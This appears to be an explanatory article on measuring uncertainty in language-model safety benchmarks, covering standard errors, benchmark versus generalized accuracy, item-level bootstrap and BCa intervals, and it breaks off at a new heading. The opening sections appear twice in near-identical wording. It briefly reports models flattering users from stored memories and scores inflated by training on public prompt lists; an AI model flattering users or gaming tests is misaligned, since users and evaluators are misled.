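# Item-level bootstrap confidence intervals and small-sample overfitting in language-model safety benchmarks

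## What does a safety score from a limited set of prompts tell us?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that researchers send to a model to measure how often it replies harmfully. The lists are short, commonly 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers usually publish the result as a single percentage. Another list of the same length, or a second run of the same list, would probably have given a somewhat different percentage. One way to estimate how different is the item-level bootstrap, in which a computer redraws the benchmark's own prompts at random many times and recomputes the score after each draw. A related problem, small-sample overfitting, can occur when researchers use a few dozen prompts to build or choose a predictor of unsafe behaviour. The predictor can fit chance features of those prompts and lose its accuracy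 on new ones.

### A benchmark run, step by step

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen et al., 2023) contains 100 English prompts across five areas of harm. The prompts are blunt requests about topics such as self-harm, violence and illegal activity, and a safe model should decline them. *HELM Safety* (2024), a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, tests many models on this benchmark and four others.

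According to *SimpleSafetyTests*, Stanford AIMS Lab's entry in a catalogue of benchmark data, the HELM version of the benchmark covers 81 models. HELM sends each prompt to the model without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation). An automated classifier rates the model's reply from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with intermediate ratings allowed. The model's score is its average rating over the 100 prompts.

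In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, collected HELM's scores for six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 1.00, Llama 4 Maverick 0.99, DeepSeek's R1 0.98, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.97 and Grok-4 0.92. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is equivalent to eight prompts.

### Scores, errors and intervals

An item is one test prompt together with every response to it and every score for those responses. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 items. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four small open models, so the data for one model consist of 876 items and 17,520 responses. Some guidance uses "item" only for the question.

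Models choose their words partly by chance. A sampling seed is a number that fixes the randomness of one run, so a model may refuse a prompt under seed 42 but comply under seed 43. Larsen used seeds 42 to 46 at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words. A training seed instead fixes the randomness of the training process, and changing it produces a different model.

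The judge is the person, rule or model that labels a response safe or unsafe. Vidgen and colleagues tested five ready-made safety filters as judges and found large differences in performance. Larsen used two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to label each response as refuse, partial or comply.

These labels give two rates. The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declines the request, and the harmful-response rate is the share that the judge labels as complying with a harmful request. With Larsen's first judge, Llama 3.1 8B had a refusal rate of 83.1% and a harmful-response rate of 5.9%. The remaining responses, about 11%, were partial, meaning they gave limited information with warnings. Counting every response that wasn't a refusal as harmful would give a rate of about 17%, nearly three times the measured one.

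The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the value that it estimates, over many samples of the same size. When each of *n* responses counts as either safe or unsafe and a share *p* of them is safe, the usual formula is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

If a model gives 92 safe responses to 100 prompts, the standard error of its score is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. A confidence interval is a range around the score, calculated by a method that should capture the true value a stated percentage of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the common 95% interval for evaluations of language models. This interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 86.7% to 97.3%. Grok-4's 0.92 on HELM may include some intermediate ratings, and graded scores vary less than yes-or-no scores with the same average, so 2.7 points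 is an upper limit on its standard error.

Coverage is how often, over repeated studies, the interval contains the true value. If a thousand teams each collected their own 100 prompts and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of those intervals should contain the true value. If only 870 do, the coverage is 87% and the intervals are too narrow. Coverage describes the method, so we can't tell from a single interval whether it contains the true value. The formula above also gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score of 1.00, even though 100 safe answers don't prove that the model will never give an unsafe one.

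How much this matters depends on the length of the list. Stanford CRFM cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluations of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024. Many safety claims therefore depend on a few lists. The list sizes in the table come from Stanford AIMS Lab's entries for *HarmBench*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team*, the original *XSTest* paper (Röttger et al., 2023), and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025). The last two columns apply the formula to an imaginary model that scores 90% on each list.

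| Benchmark | Kind of prompt | Prompts | Standard error at 90% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | blunt harmful requests | 100 | 3.0 points | 84.1–95.9% |
| XSTest, unsafe part | harmful requests that resemble harmless ones | 200 | 2.1 points | 85.8–94.2% |
| XSTest, safe part | harmless requests that sound dangerous | 250 | 1.9 points | 86.3–93.7% |
| StrongREJECT | harmful requests | 313 | 1.7 points | 86.7–93.3% |
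| HarmBench (HELM version) | harmful requests, including cybercrime and weapons | 400 | 1.5 points | 87.1–92.9% |
| Anthropic Red Team (HELM version) | prompts from people who tried to provoke the model | 995 | 1.0 point | 88.1–91.9% |

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of prompts, so HarmBench, with four times as many prompts as SimpleSafetyTests, gives an interval half as wide. XSTest has two rows because refusing is correct for one part of the benchmark and wrong for the other. HELM combines both parts into a single score over all 450 prompts.

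Many studies do not use the full lists. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations on subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. With 40 prompts, the imaginary model's interval would run from about 81% to 99%, so the model might fail on nearly one request in five or on only one in a hundred. Beyer and colleagues also found that few safety papers report any uncertainty. Official guidance has begun to recommend reporting it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to run several trials per item and to report standard errors or intervals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and bodies including the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, published the document. It mostly covers capability tests, however, and excludes refusal testing.

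### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The "true value" of a safety score, a term used loosely so far, can mean two things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) devoted much of its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), to the difference. The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. For a safety benchmark, "accuracy" can stand for the share of safe responses.

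Two models with the same safety score can behave very differently. Suppose Model A always refuses 92 of a benchmark's 100 prompts and always complies with the other eight, while Model B has a 92% chance of refusing any prompt, whether or not it is in the benchmark. Suppose also that each model answers every prompt once, the judge makes no mistakes, and both score 92.

For generalized accuracy, A and B have the same interval, 86.7% to 97.3%. A's uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, since another hundred might have contained five that A complies with, or twelve. B's comes from random variation in its answers. For benchmark accuracy, the intervals differ. A's benchmark accuracy is exactly 92%, and every rerun would return 92, so the correct interval has no width. B might score 89 on one rerun and 95 on another, so its interval stays as wide as before. Distinguishing A from B requires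 several answers per prompt.

Real models lie between A and B, and the same pattern appears in NIST's data. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of them about safety. In NIST's summary of the results for one benchmark, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the selection of the items. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual method, which takes the average score and its simple standard error, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The report also proposes mixed models, a regression technique that separates differences between items from inconsistency in a model's answers to the same item. These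 can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

A safety claim usually depends on generalized accuracy. A developer who announces that a model refuses requests for help with violence is talking about the requests users will send, which will hardly ever match a listed prompt word for word. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, similarly observes that people report any benchmark score because they expect it to hold beyond the particular items, and that they use it to justify deploying a model, to rank laboratories or to certify a system as safe. Generalized accuracy also matters for safety because the best-known prompt lists are public. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model trained on prompts from a dataset will look more robust on that dataset or on similar data. Such a model could have a benchmark accuracy near 100% and a much lower generalized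 accuracy.

Benchmark accuracy is enough for an engineer checking whether an update changed a model's behaviour on a fixed list of 100 prompts, or for someone trying to reproduce a leaderboard figure. Neither needs to generalize to a wider population of prompts. NIST lets evaluators decide whether to generalize and asks them to state their choice.

### The assumption of a larger population

To speak of generalized accuracy at all, one has to suppose that the listed prompts came from somewhere. Miller makes the supposition explicit. The questions in an evaluation, on his account, are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. The score on question *i* then splits into two parts,

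*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the average score that the model would get on that question over many attempts and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of this one attempt, which averages out to zero. The target is *μ*, the mean of *x* over the whole super-population. If the draws are random and independent, the average of the observed scores estimates *μ*, and the standard error and the interval given above follow from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws scatter around their mean in a bell-shaped curve. The bootstrap relies on the same supposition, since redrawing items from the list stands in for drawing new ones from the population.

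The prompts in a safety benchmark are not drawn at random, so a serious objection is that there is no population for the interval to describe. XSTest, for example, contains 25 unsafe prompts for each of eight types by design. Beyer and colleagues report that researchers who work with subsets often pick the harder prompts or discard those they consider poor, and in many cases document the selection badly or not at all. The *Validity* chapter describes benchmarks in general as convenience samples from existing data. Selection can also bias the score. If someone keeps only the hardest requests, the measured harmful-response rate will be well above the rate for ordinary harmful requests, and the interval will be built around that inflated rate.

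The best reply accepts most of this but describes the population more modestly, as the prompts that the same people would write or select by following the same instructions. If they made more lists of 100 prompts this way, the scores would vary from list to list, and the interval estimates by how much. This closely fits the distinction in *Validity* between two kinds of generalization. Larger item pools and tighter intervals mean less error in estimating performance on more items of the same kind, but they don't show whether that performance carries over to differently worded requests or to real use.

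I think "same way" is a demanding condition, though. HELM's version of HarmBench gives the model each harmful request directly and grades the reply with HELM's own classifier, whereas the original applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. An interval for HELM's score is therefore no guide to the original's. And where researchers chose 50 prompts from a larger set by criteria they never wrote down, even the population of prompts chosen the same way is undefined, so a reader cannot tell what the interval refers to.

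## What does a safety score from a limited set of prompts tell us?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. A safety benchmark is a fixed list of test prompts that researchers send to a model to measure how often it replies in a harmful way. The lists are short, commonly one hundred to five hundred prompts, and researchers usually publish the result as a single percentage. Another list of the same length, or a second run of the same list, would probably have given a somewhat different percentage. The item-level bootstrap is one of several statistical methods for estimating the size of that difference. It repeatedly draws a new set of prompts at random from the benchmark's own prompts and recomputes the score each time. A related problem, small-sample overfitting, arises when researchers use a few dozen prompts to build or choose a predictor of unsafe behaviour. The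 predictor can fit chance features of those prompts and lose accuracy on new ones.

### A benchmark run, step by step

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen et al., 2023) contains 100 English prompts in five areas of harm. The prompts are blunt requests about matters such as self-harm, violence and illegal activity, and the benchmark tests whether a model responds safely. *HELM Safety* (2024), a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, runs this benchmark and four others on many models.

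According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, an entry in a catalogue of benchmark data, the HELM version covers 81 models. HELM sends each prompt to the model without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation). An automated classifier then rates the model's reply from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), sometimes giving an intermediate value. The model's score is the average over the 100 prompts.

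In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, collected HELM's scores for six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 1.00, Llama 4 Maverick 0.99, DeepSeek's R1 0.98, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.97 and Grok-4 0.92. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is eight prompts.

### Scores, errors and intervals

An item here is one test prompt together with every response to it and every score for those responses, though some guidance uses "item" for the prompt alone. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 items. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four small open models, so its data for one model consist of 876 items and 17,520 responses.

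Models choose their words partly by chance. A seed is a number that fixes the randomness of one run, so a model may refuse a request under seed 42 but comply under seed 43. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Larsen used seeds 42 to 46 at each of four temperatures. These are sampling seeds. Changing a training seed, which fixes the randomness of training, produces a different model.

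The judge is the person, rule or model that labels a response safe or unsafe. Vidgen and colleagues tried five ready-made safety filters as judges and found large differences in performance. Larsen used two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and had them label responses as refuse, partial or comply.

These labels give two rates: the refusal rate, which is the share of responses in which the model declines the request, and the harmful-response rate, which is the share that the judge finds to comply with a harmful request. With Larsen's first judge, Llama 3.1 8B had a refusal rate of 83.1% and a harmful-response rate of 5.9%. The remaining responses, about 11%, were partial, giving some limited information with caveats or warnings. Inferring from the refusal rate that 17% of responses were harmful would therefore give nearly three times the measured rate.

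The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the value that it estimates, over many samples of the same size. When each of *n* responses counts as either safe or unsafe and a share *p* of them is safe, the usual formula is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

If a model gives 92 safe responses to 100 prompts, its score has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. A confidence interval is a range around the score, calculated by a method that should capture the true value with a stated frequency. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for the common 95% interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 86.7% to 97.3% here. Grok-4's 0.92 on HELM may include some intermediate ratings. Graded scores vary less than yes-or-no scores with the same average, so Grok-4's standard error is at most 2.7 points.

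Coverage is how often the interval contains the true value over repeated studies. If a thousand teams each collected their own 100 prompts and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of those intervals should contain the true value. If only 870 do, the coverage is 87% and the intervals are too narrow. Coverage describes the method for computing intervals, and nobody can tell from a single interval whether it contains the true value. The formula above is also flawed because it gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score of 1.00, even though 100 safe answers don't prove that the model will never give an unsafe one.

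How much this matters depends on the length of the list. According to a count cited by Stanford CRFM, researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024, so many claims depend on a few lists. The sizes in the table come from Stanford AIMS Lab's entries for *HarmBench*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team*, the original *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023), and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns apply the formula to a hypothetical model that scores 90% on each list.

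| Benchmark | Kind of prompt | Prompts | Standard error at 90% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | blunt harmful requests | 100 | 3.0 points | 84.1–95.9% |
| XSTest, unsafe part | harmful requests that resemble harmless ones | 200 | 2.1 points | 85.8–94.2% |
| XSTest, safe part | harmless requests that sound dangerous | 250 | 1.9 points | 86.3–93.7% |
| StrongREJECT | harmful requests | 313 | 1.7 points | 86.7–93.3% |
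| HarmBench (HELM version) | harmful requests, including cybercrime and chemical or biological harm | 400 | 1.5 points | 87.1–92.9% |
| Anthropic Red Team (HELM version) | prompts from people who tried to provoke a model | 995 | 1.0 point | 88.1–91.9% |

The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so HarmBench, with four times as many as SimpleSafetyTests, has an interval half as wide. XSTest needs two rows because a refusal is correct in one part and a mistake in the other, so a single score over all 450 prompts would mix correct refusals with mistaken ones.

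Many studies use only part of the full lists. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations on subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. At 40 prompts, the imaginary model's interval would run from about 81% to 99%, which is compatible with failing on nearly one request in five or on one in a hundred. Beyer and colleagues also found that safety papers rarely report any uncertainty. Official guidance has begun to ask for it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to run several trials per item and to report standard errors or intervals. The network has ten members, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. However, the document mostly concerns capability tests and excludes refusal testing from its scope.

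### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The "true value" in these definitions can mean either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. For a safety benchmark, "accuracy" can stand for the share of safe responses.

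Two hypothetical models each answer the same 100 prompts once, and the judge makes no mistakes. Model A always refuses 92 of these prompts and always complies with the other eight. Model B has a 92% chance of refusing any prompt, including prompts outside this set. Model A scores 92, and Model B happens to score 92 as well.

For generalized accuracy, the correct interval is 86.7% to 97.3% for both A and B. A's uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, since another hundred might have contained five that A complies with, or twelve. B's comes from randomness in its answers. For benchmark accuracy, the intervals differ. A would score 92% on every rerun, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 92% and the correct interval has no width. B might score 89% on one rerun and 95% on another, and its interval stays as wide as before. Distinguishing A from B requires several answers per prompt.

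Real models lie somewhere between A and B, and the pattern holds in NIST's data. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of them about safety. In NIST's summary for one of these, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the selection of the items. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual method, which takes the average and its simple standard error, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also propose mixed models, a regression technique that separates differences between items from inconsistency within them. These can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

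A safety claim usually depends on generalized accuracy. When a developer says that a model refuses requests for help with violence, the claim is about requests that users will send, which will hardly ever match a listed prompt word for word. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement, notes that people report benchmark scores because they expect them to hold beyond the particular items, and use them to deploy models, rank laboratories or certify systems as safe. Generalized accuracy also matters for safety because the best-known prompt lists are public. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model trained on prompts from a dataset will look more robust when tested on that dataset or similar data. Such a model could have a benchmark accuracy near 100% and a much lower generalized accuracy.

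Benchmark accuracy is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether last night's update changed the model's behaviour on a fixed list of 100 prompts, or for someone trying to reproduce a leaderboard figure. Neither needs to generalise to a wider population of prompts. NIST lets evaluators choose whether to generalise and recommends that they state their choice.

### The assumption of a larger population

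To speak of generalized accuracy at all, one has to suppose that the listed prompts came from somewhere. Miller makes the supposition explicit. The questions in an evaluation, on his account, are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. The score on question *i* then splits into two parts,

*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the average score that the model would get on that question over many attempts and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of this one attempt, which averages out to zero. The target is *μ*, the mean of *x* over the whole super-population. If the draws are random and independent, the average of the observed scores estimates *μ*, and the standard error and the interval follow from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws scatter around their mean in a bell-shaped curve. The bootstrap relies on the same supposition,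 since redrawing items from the list stands in for drawing new ones from the population.

A serious objection is that nobody drew the prompts of a safety benchmark at random, so there is no population for the interval to describe. XSTest contains 25 unsafe prompts for each of eight types by design. Beyer and colleagues report that researchers who work with subsets often pick the harder prompts or discard those they consider poor, and in many cases document the selection badly or not at all. The *Validity* chapter describes AI benchmarks in general as convenience samples of existing data. Selection can also bias the score itself. Someone who keeps only the requests that models handle worst will measure a harmful-response rate well above the rate for ordinary harmful requests, and the interval will be built around that inflated rate.

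The best reply to this objection accepts most of it but defines the population more modestly, as the prompts that the same people would write or select under the same instructions. If they made more lists of 100 prompts, the scores would vary from list to list, and the interval is an estimate of how much. The *Validity* chapter supports this reading and also marks its limit. A larger item pool and a tighter interval mean less error in estimating performance on more items of the same kind, but they don't show whether that performance carries over to differently worded requests or to real use.

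A bootstrap interval for a safety score applies only to prompts that are collected, presented and graded in the same way. HELM's version of HarmBench puts each harmful request to the model directly and grades the reply with HELM's own classifier, whereas the original applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses another classifier. An interval for HELM's score therefore does not apply to the original's, although both are called HarmBench. If researchers chose 50 prompts from a larger set by criteria they never wrote down, a reader cannot tell what population of prompts the interval describes.

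### Three sources of variation

A safety score depends on which prompts the benchmark includes, how the model happened to answer, and how the judge labelled the answers. Any of these could have turned out differently, and Larsen's data contain an example of each. A keyword search sorted the 876 prompts into 12 categories, and the 112 prompts about copyright had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. A benchmark without them would have shown a lower harmful-response rate for the same model. At the highest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt under five seeds, and for 23.6% of the prompts its answers received more than one label. When two judges labelled the same responses from that model, Llama 3.1 70B gave a refusal rate of 83.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 79.3%.

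Collecting more responses to each prompt reduces the uncertainty from random variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces both. Collecting more prompts or responses doesn't remove a consistent difference in how two judges score them.

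## How is a confidence interval computed by resampling prompts?

The item-level bootstrap resamples a benchmark's existing prompts because writing many new sets of prompts is rarely practical. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap as a general way to estimate how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample.

The method came to language technology through machine translation. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, spelled out a procedure that earlier papers had only hinted at. Translation researchers scored their systems with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU is computed over a whole test set and isn't an average of sentence scores, so the usual standard error doesn't apply. Koehn resampled a test set of 300 sentences 1,000 times, dropped the 25 highest and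 25 lowest scores, and took the range of the rest as the 95% interval. To check the method, he treated the score on his full collection of 30,000 test sentences as close to the true score. He then computed 100 intervals, each from a different set of 300 sentences spread across the collection, and 97 of them contained that score.

### The procedure

For a safety benchmark of *n* prompts the steps are these.

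1. List the *n* items, each with all its responses and all their labels.
2. Draw *n* items at random from the list, with replacement, so that the same item can come up more than once.
3. Compute the score on the drawn items in exactly the way that produced the published score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times, keeping each score.
5. Sort the *B* scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

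In pseudocode:

```
for b = 1 to B:
    resample = draw n items from the benchmark, with replacement
    score[b] = harmful_response_rate(resample)
lower = 2.5th percentile of score
upper = 97.5th percentile of score
```

Statisticians call the result a percentile interval. The procedure requires no new responses from the model, since it only recounts existing labels.

Scores vary between redraws because the prompts are drawn with replacement. A typical redraw leaves out about 37 of the 100 prompts and includes others two or three times. If the repeated prompts are the ones that produced harmful responses, the harmful-response rate goes up. Without replacement, every redraw would contain the same 100 prompts in a different order and have the same score.

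Resampling must keep all the responses to a prompt together, because they tend to be alike. Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts five times, and 12 prompts get five harmful responses each while the other 88 get none. The harmful-response rate is 60 out of 500, or 12%. Resampling the 500 responses one by one gives an interval of about 9% to 15%, while resampling whole prompts gives about 6% to 19%. The wider interval is the right one for generalized accuracy, because the four extra responses to each prompt gave the same result as the first.

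### Twelve harmful responses out of a hundred

If the model answers each of the 100 prompts once and 12 responses are harmful, the percentile interval can be calculated without simulating any resamples. A resample consists of 100 independent draws, each with a 0.12 probability of picking a harmful response. The number of harmful responses in a resample therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 12% of the time. Efron used yes-or-no data like this as the simplest example of the bootstrap.

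The ends of the interval are then the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that binomial distribution. A resample has 5 or fewer harmful responses with probability 1.5% and 6 or fewer with probability 3.7%, so the 2.5th percentile is 6. It has 18 or fewer with probability 97.2% and 19 or fewer with probability 98.5%, so the 97.5th percentile is 19. The percentile interval is therefore 6% to 19%. Only whole percentages are possible because each resample has 100 prompts and a whole number of harmful responses.

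The normal formula from the previous section, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 5.6% to 18.4%. This is close to the bootstrap interval because the binomial distribution has the same standard error as the formula, 3.2 points here. They differ slightly because the formula's interval is symmetric around 12%, while the binomial distribution has a slightly longer tail on the high side. The Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that would make 12 harmful responses unsurprising, is 7.0% to 19.8%.

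### What more resamples can and cannot do

Efron distinguished the bootstrap distribution, which the data determine completely, from the approximation a computer makes by drawing random resamples. The number of resamples, *B*, affects only the approximation. In the example above, the exact interval is 6% to 19%. With 1,000 resamples and Koehn's rule of dropping the top and bottom 25 scores, the upper end comes out as 18% instead of 19% in about three runs out of ten. With 10,000 resamples (dropping the top and bottom 250), this happens in about one run out of thirty, and with 100,000 it practically never happens.

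As *B* grows, the interval settles at 6% to 19%, and only new data from the model would narrow it. In a simulation by Efron, little of the uncertainty came from resampling. He drew samples of 13 observations and used the bootstrap to estimate the typical error of each sample's median. Over 200 samples, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.32 with 100 resamples each. He calculated that an infinite number of resamples would have reduced it only to 0.31. The remaining variation came from having only 13 observations in each sample.

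The number of resamples varies. Koehn used 1,000, and Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, uses 10,000 by default. Either takes seconds or less for a few hundred yes-or-no labels, so there is little reason to use so few that the interval's endpoints change when someone reruns the script.

### Whole prompts in a published benchmark

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the item-level bootstrap to a benchmark for assistants that remember facts about their users. The benchmark has 200 prompts that test whether a stored fact leaks into an unrelated conversation, 200 that test whether stored beliefs make the model flatter the user, and 100 where the model should use the memory. For the first two groups, each of 18 models answered every prompt three times. A language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of memory,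 and a rating of 3 or more counted as a failure. A prompt counted as failed if any of its three responses failed.

To compute each interval, Pulipaka and colleagues drew prompts with replacement, took all the responses to each drawn prompt, and recalculated the failure rate. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates as the ends of the interval. They say they resampled prompts because responses to the same prompt are likely to fail together, while the prompts themselves can be treated as independent draws from one process.

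The published figures can be checked against a binomial calculation because the any-of-three rule leaves one verdict per prompt. GPT-5.2 failed on 8 of the 200 leakage prompts (4.0%). The 2.5% and 97.5% points of the matching binomial distribution are 3 and 14 failures, or 1.5% and 7.0%, which are exactly the endpoints of the published interval.

The rule for combining responses affects the result more than the resampling does. On the leakage prompts, Llama 3.3 70B had a failure rate of 7.5% (interval 4.5% to 11.0%) when one response per prompt was scored, and 17.5% (12.0% to 23.0%) when a prompt counted as failed if any of three responses failed. The intervals don't overlap, but both are valid because the first estimates how often a single response fails and the second estimates how often a user who asked three times would see at least one failure.

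The intervals assume that prompts are independent, which may not be true here. Pulipaka and colleagues generated their prompts with an automated search that varied earlier prompts and favoured those on which three target models failed. They then filtered the results against other models, removed near-duplicates, and had people review the rest. Prompts that came from the same starting idea may still resemble one another, which would make the intervals too narrow. The intervals also apply only to the kind of prompts this process produces, and the leakage prompts were chosen to be hard. On a sample of 72 prompts, the filtering step raised the average leakage failure rate of five models by about 15 points.

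### Other ways to use repeated responses

Analysts sometimes resample the responses within each prompt as well as the prompts themselves, because they suspect that resampling only whole prompts ignores the randomness of the responses. In 2026, engineers at the job site Indeed tested this and other variants on a simulated classifier with a true accuracy of 70%. They ran it five times on each of 200 inputs and computed a 95% interval from 5,000 resamples. They repeated this 2,000 times and counted how often the interval contained 70%.

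| What is redrawn | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, each with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Inputs, then one run from each | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Inputs, after reducing the five runs to the most common label | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

The simplest variant, which resamples whole inputs, did best. An input's average over five runs already includes random variation from those runs, so resampling the runs as well counts that variation twice. Keeping one run per input measures the uncertainty of a single-run score, but the published score averages five runs. Using the most common label among several runs fails because that label is right more often than a single run is. For example, with two labels and 70% accuracy, the majority of three runs is right about 78% of the time, so the interval would be centred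 near 78% instead of 70%.

These gaps are larger than most safety benchmarks would show, because the runs on each input in Indeed's simulation were nearly independent. When a model gives mostly the same response each time it runs on a prompt, the first three variants produce similar intervals because there is little randomness within a prompt to count twice, though resampling whole prompts still ranks best.

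### The bias-corrected and accelerated interval

The percentile interval for 12 out of 100 is too low. If the true harmful-response rate were 20%, the standard error for 100 prompts would be 4.0 points, and a result of 12% would be two standard errors away. If the true rate were 6%, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and 12% would be about two and a half standard errors away. A true rate of 20% is therefore more consistent with the data than 6%, but the percentile interval includes 6% and excludes 20%.

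The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, adjusts for this. It uses the same resampled scores but reads off different percentiles. As *ClusterBootstrap*, a paper on software for grouped data, sets out the formula, the percentile to use at each end is

Φ( *z*₀ + (*z*₀ + *z*) / (1 − *a*(*z*₀ + *z*)) ),

where *z* is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. When *z*₀ and *a* are both zero, the formula returns the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, so BCa and the percentile interval coincide.

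The bias correction *z*₀ measures whether the resampled scores centre on the original score. It is the point on the bell curve below which lies the same share of the curve as the share of resampled scores that fall below the original. If exactly half do, *z*₀ is zero. The acceleration *a* measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes. To compute it, the analyst leaves out one item at a time and records *d*ᵢ, the average of all these leave-one-out scores minus the score without item *i*. Then

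*a* = Σ*d*ᵢ³ / ( 6 (Σ*d*ᵢ²)^(3/2) ).

For 12 out of 100, *a* is 0.039. The value of *z*₀ depends on how ties are handled, which matters whenever scores are counts. About 12% of the resamples contain exactly 12 harmful responses and tie with the original. The usual formula counts only resamples strictly below the original, which gives *z*₀ = −0.115 and an interval of 6% to 18%. Counting half of the ties as below gives *z*₀ = 0.038. The interval then runs from about the 4th percentile to the 98.6th, or 7% to 20%, which is very close to Wilson's. The usual formula moves the upper end in the wrong direction. Software differs in how it computes *z*₀, and MedCalc's *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap confidence intervals* explains that the program departs from the usual formula. Anyone who reports a BCa interval for a harmful-response rate should check how the software handles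 ties.

BCa also needs more resamples. Only 14 of 1,000 resampled scores lie above the 98.6th percentile, too few to locate an endpoint there reliably. A NIST software manual advises against BCa unless the number of resamples can be large. It also warns that BCa intervals miss the true value too often when there are only about ten observations.

In theory, the coverage error of BCa shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, compared with 1/√*n* for the standard formula (Efron and Narasimhan, 2021, *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*). In Indeed's simulations, however, BCa made no measurable difference for accuracy. It raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 points for Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The accuracy result is probably weak evidence about harmful-response rates. For a single run at 70% accuracy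 on 200 inputs, *a* is about −0.01, a quarter of its size in the 12-of-100 example, so BCa had less to correct. Rates close to 0% or 100%, which are common in safety testing, have the most skew.

### Is the bootstrap needed at all?

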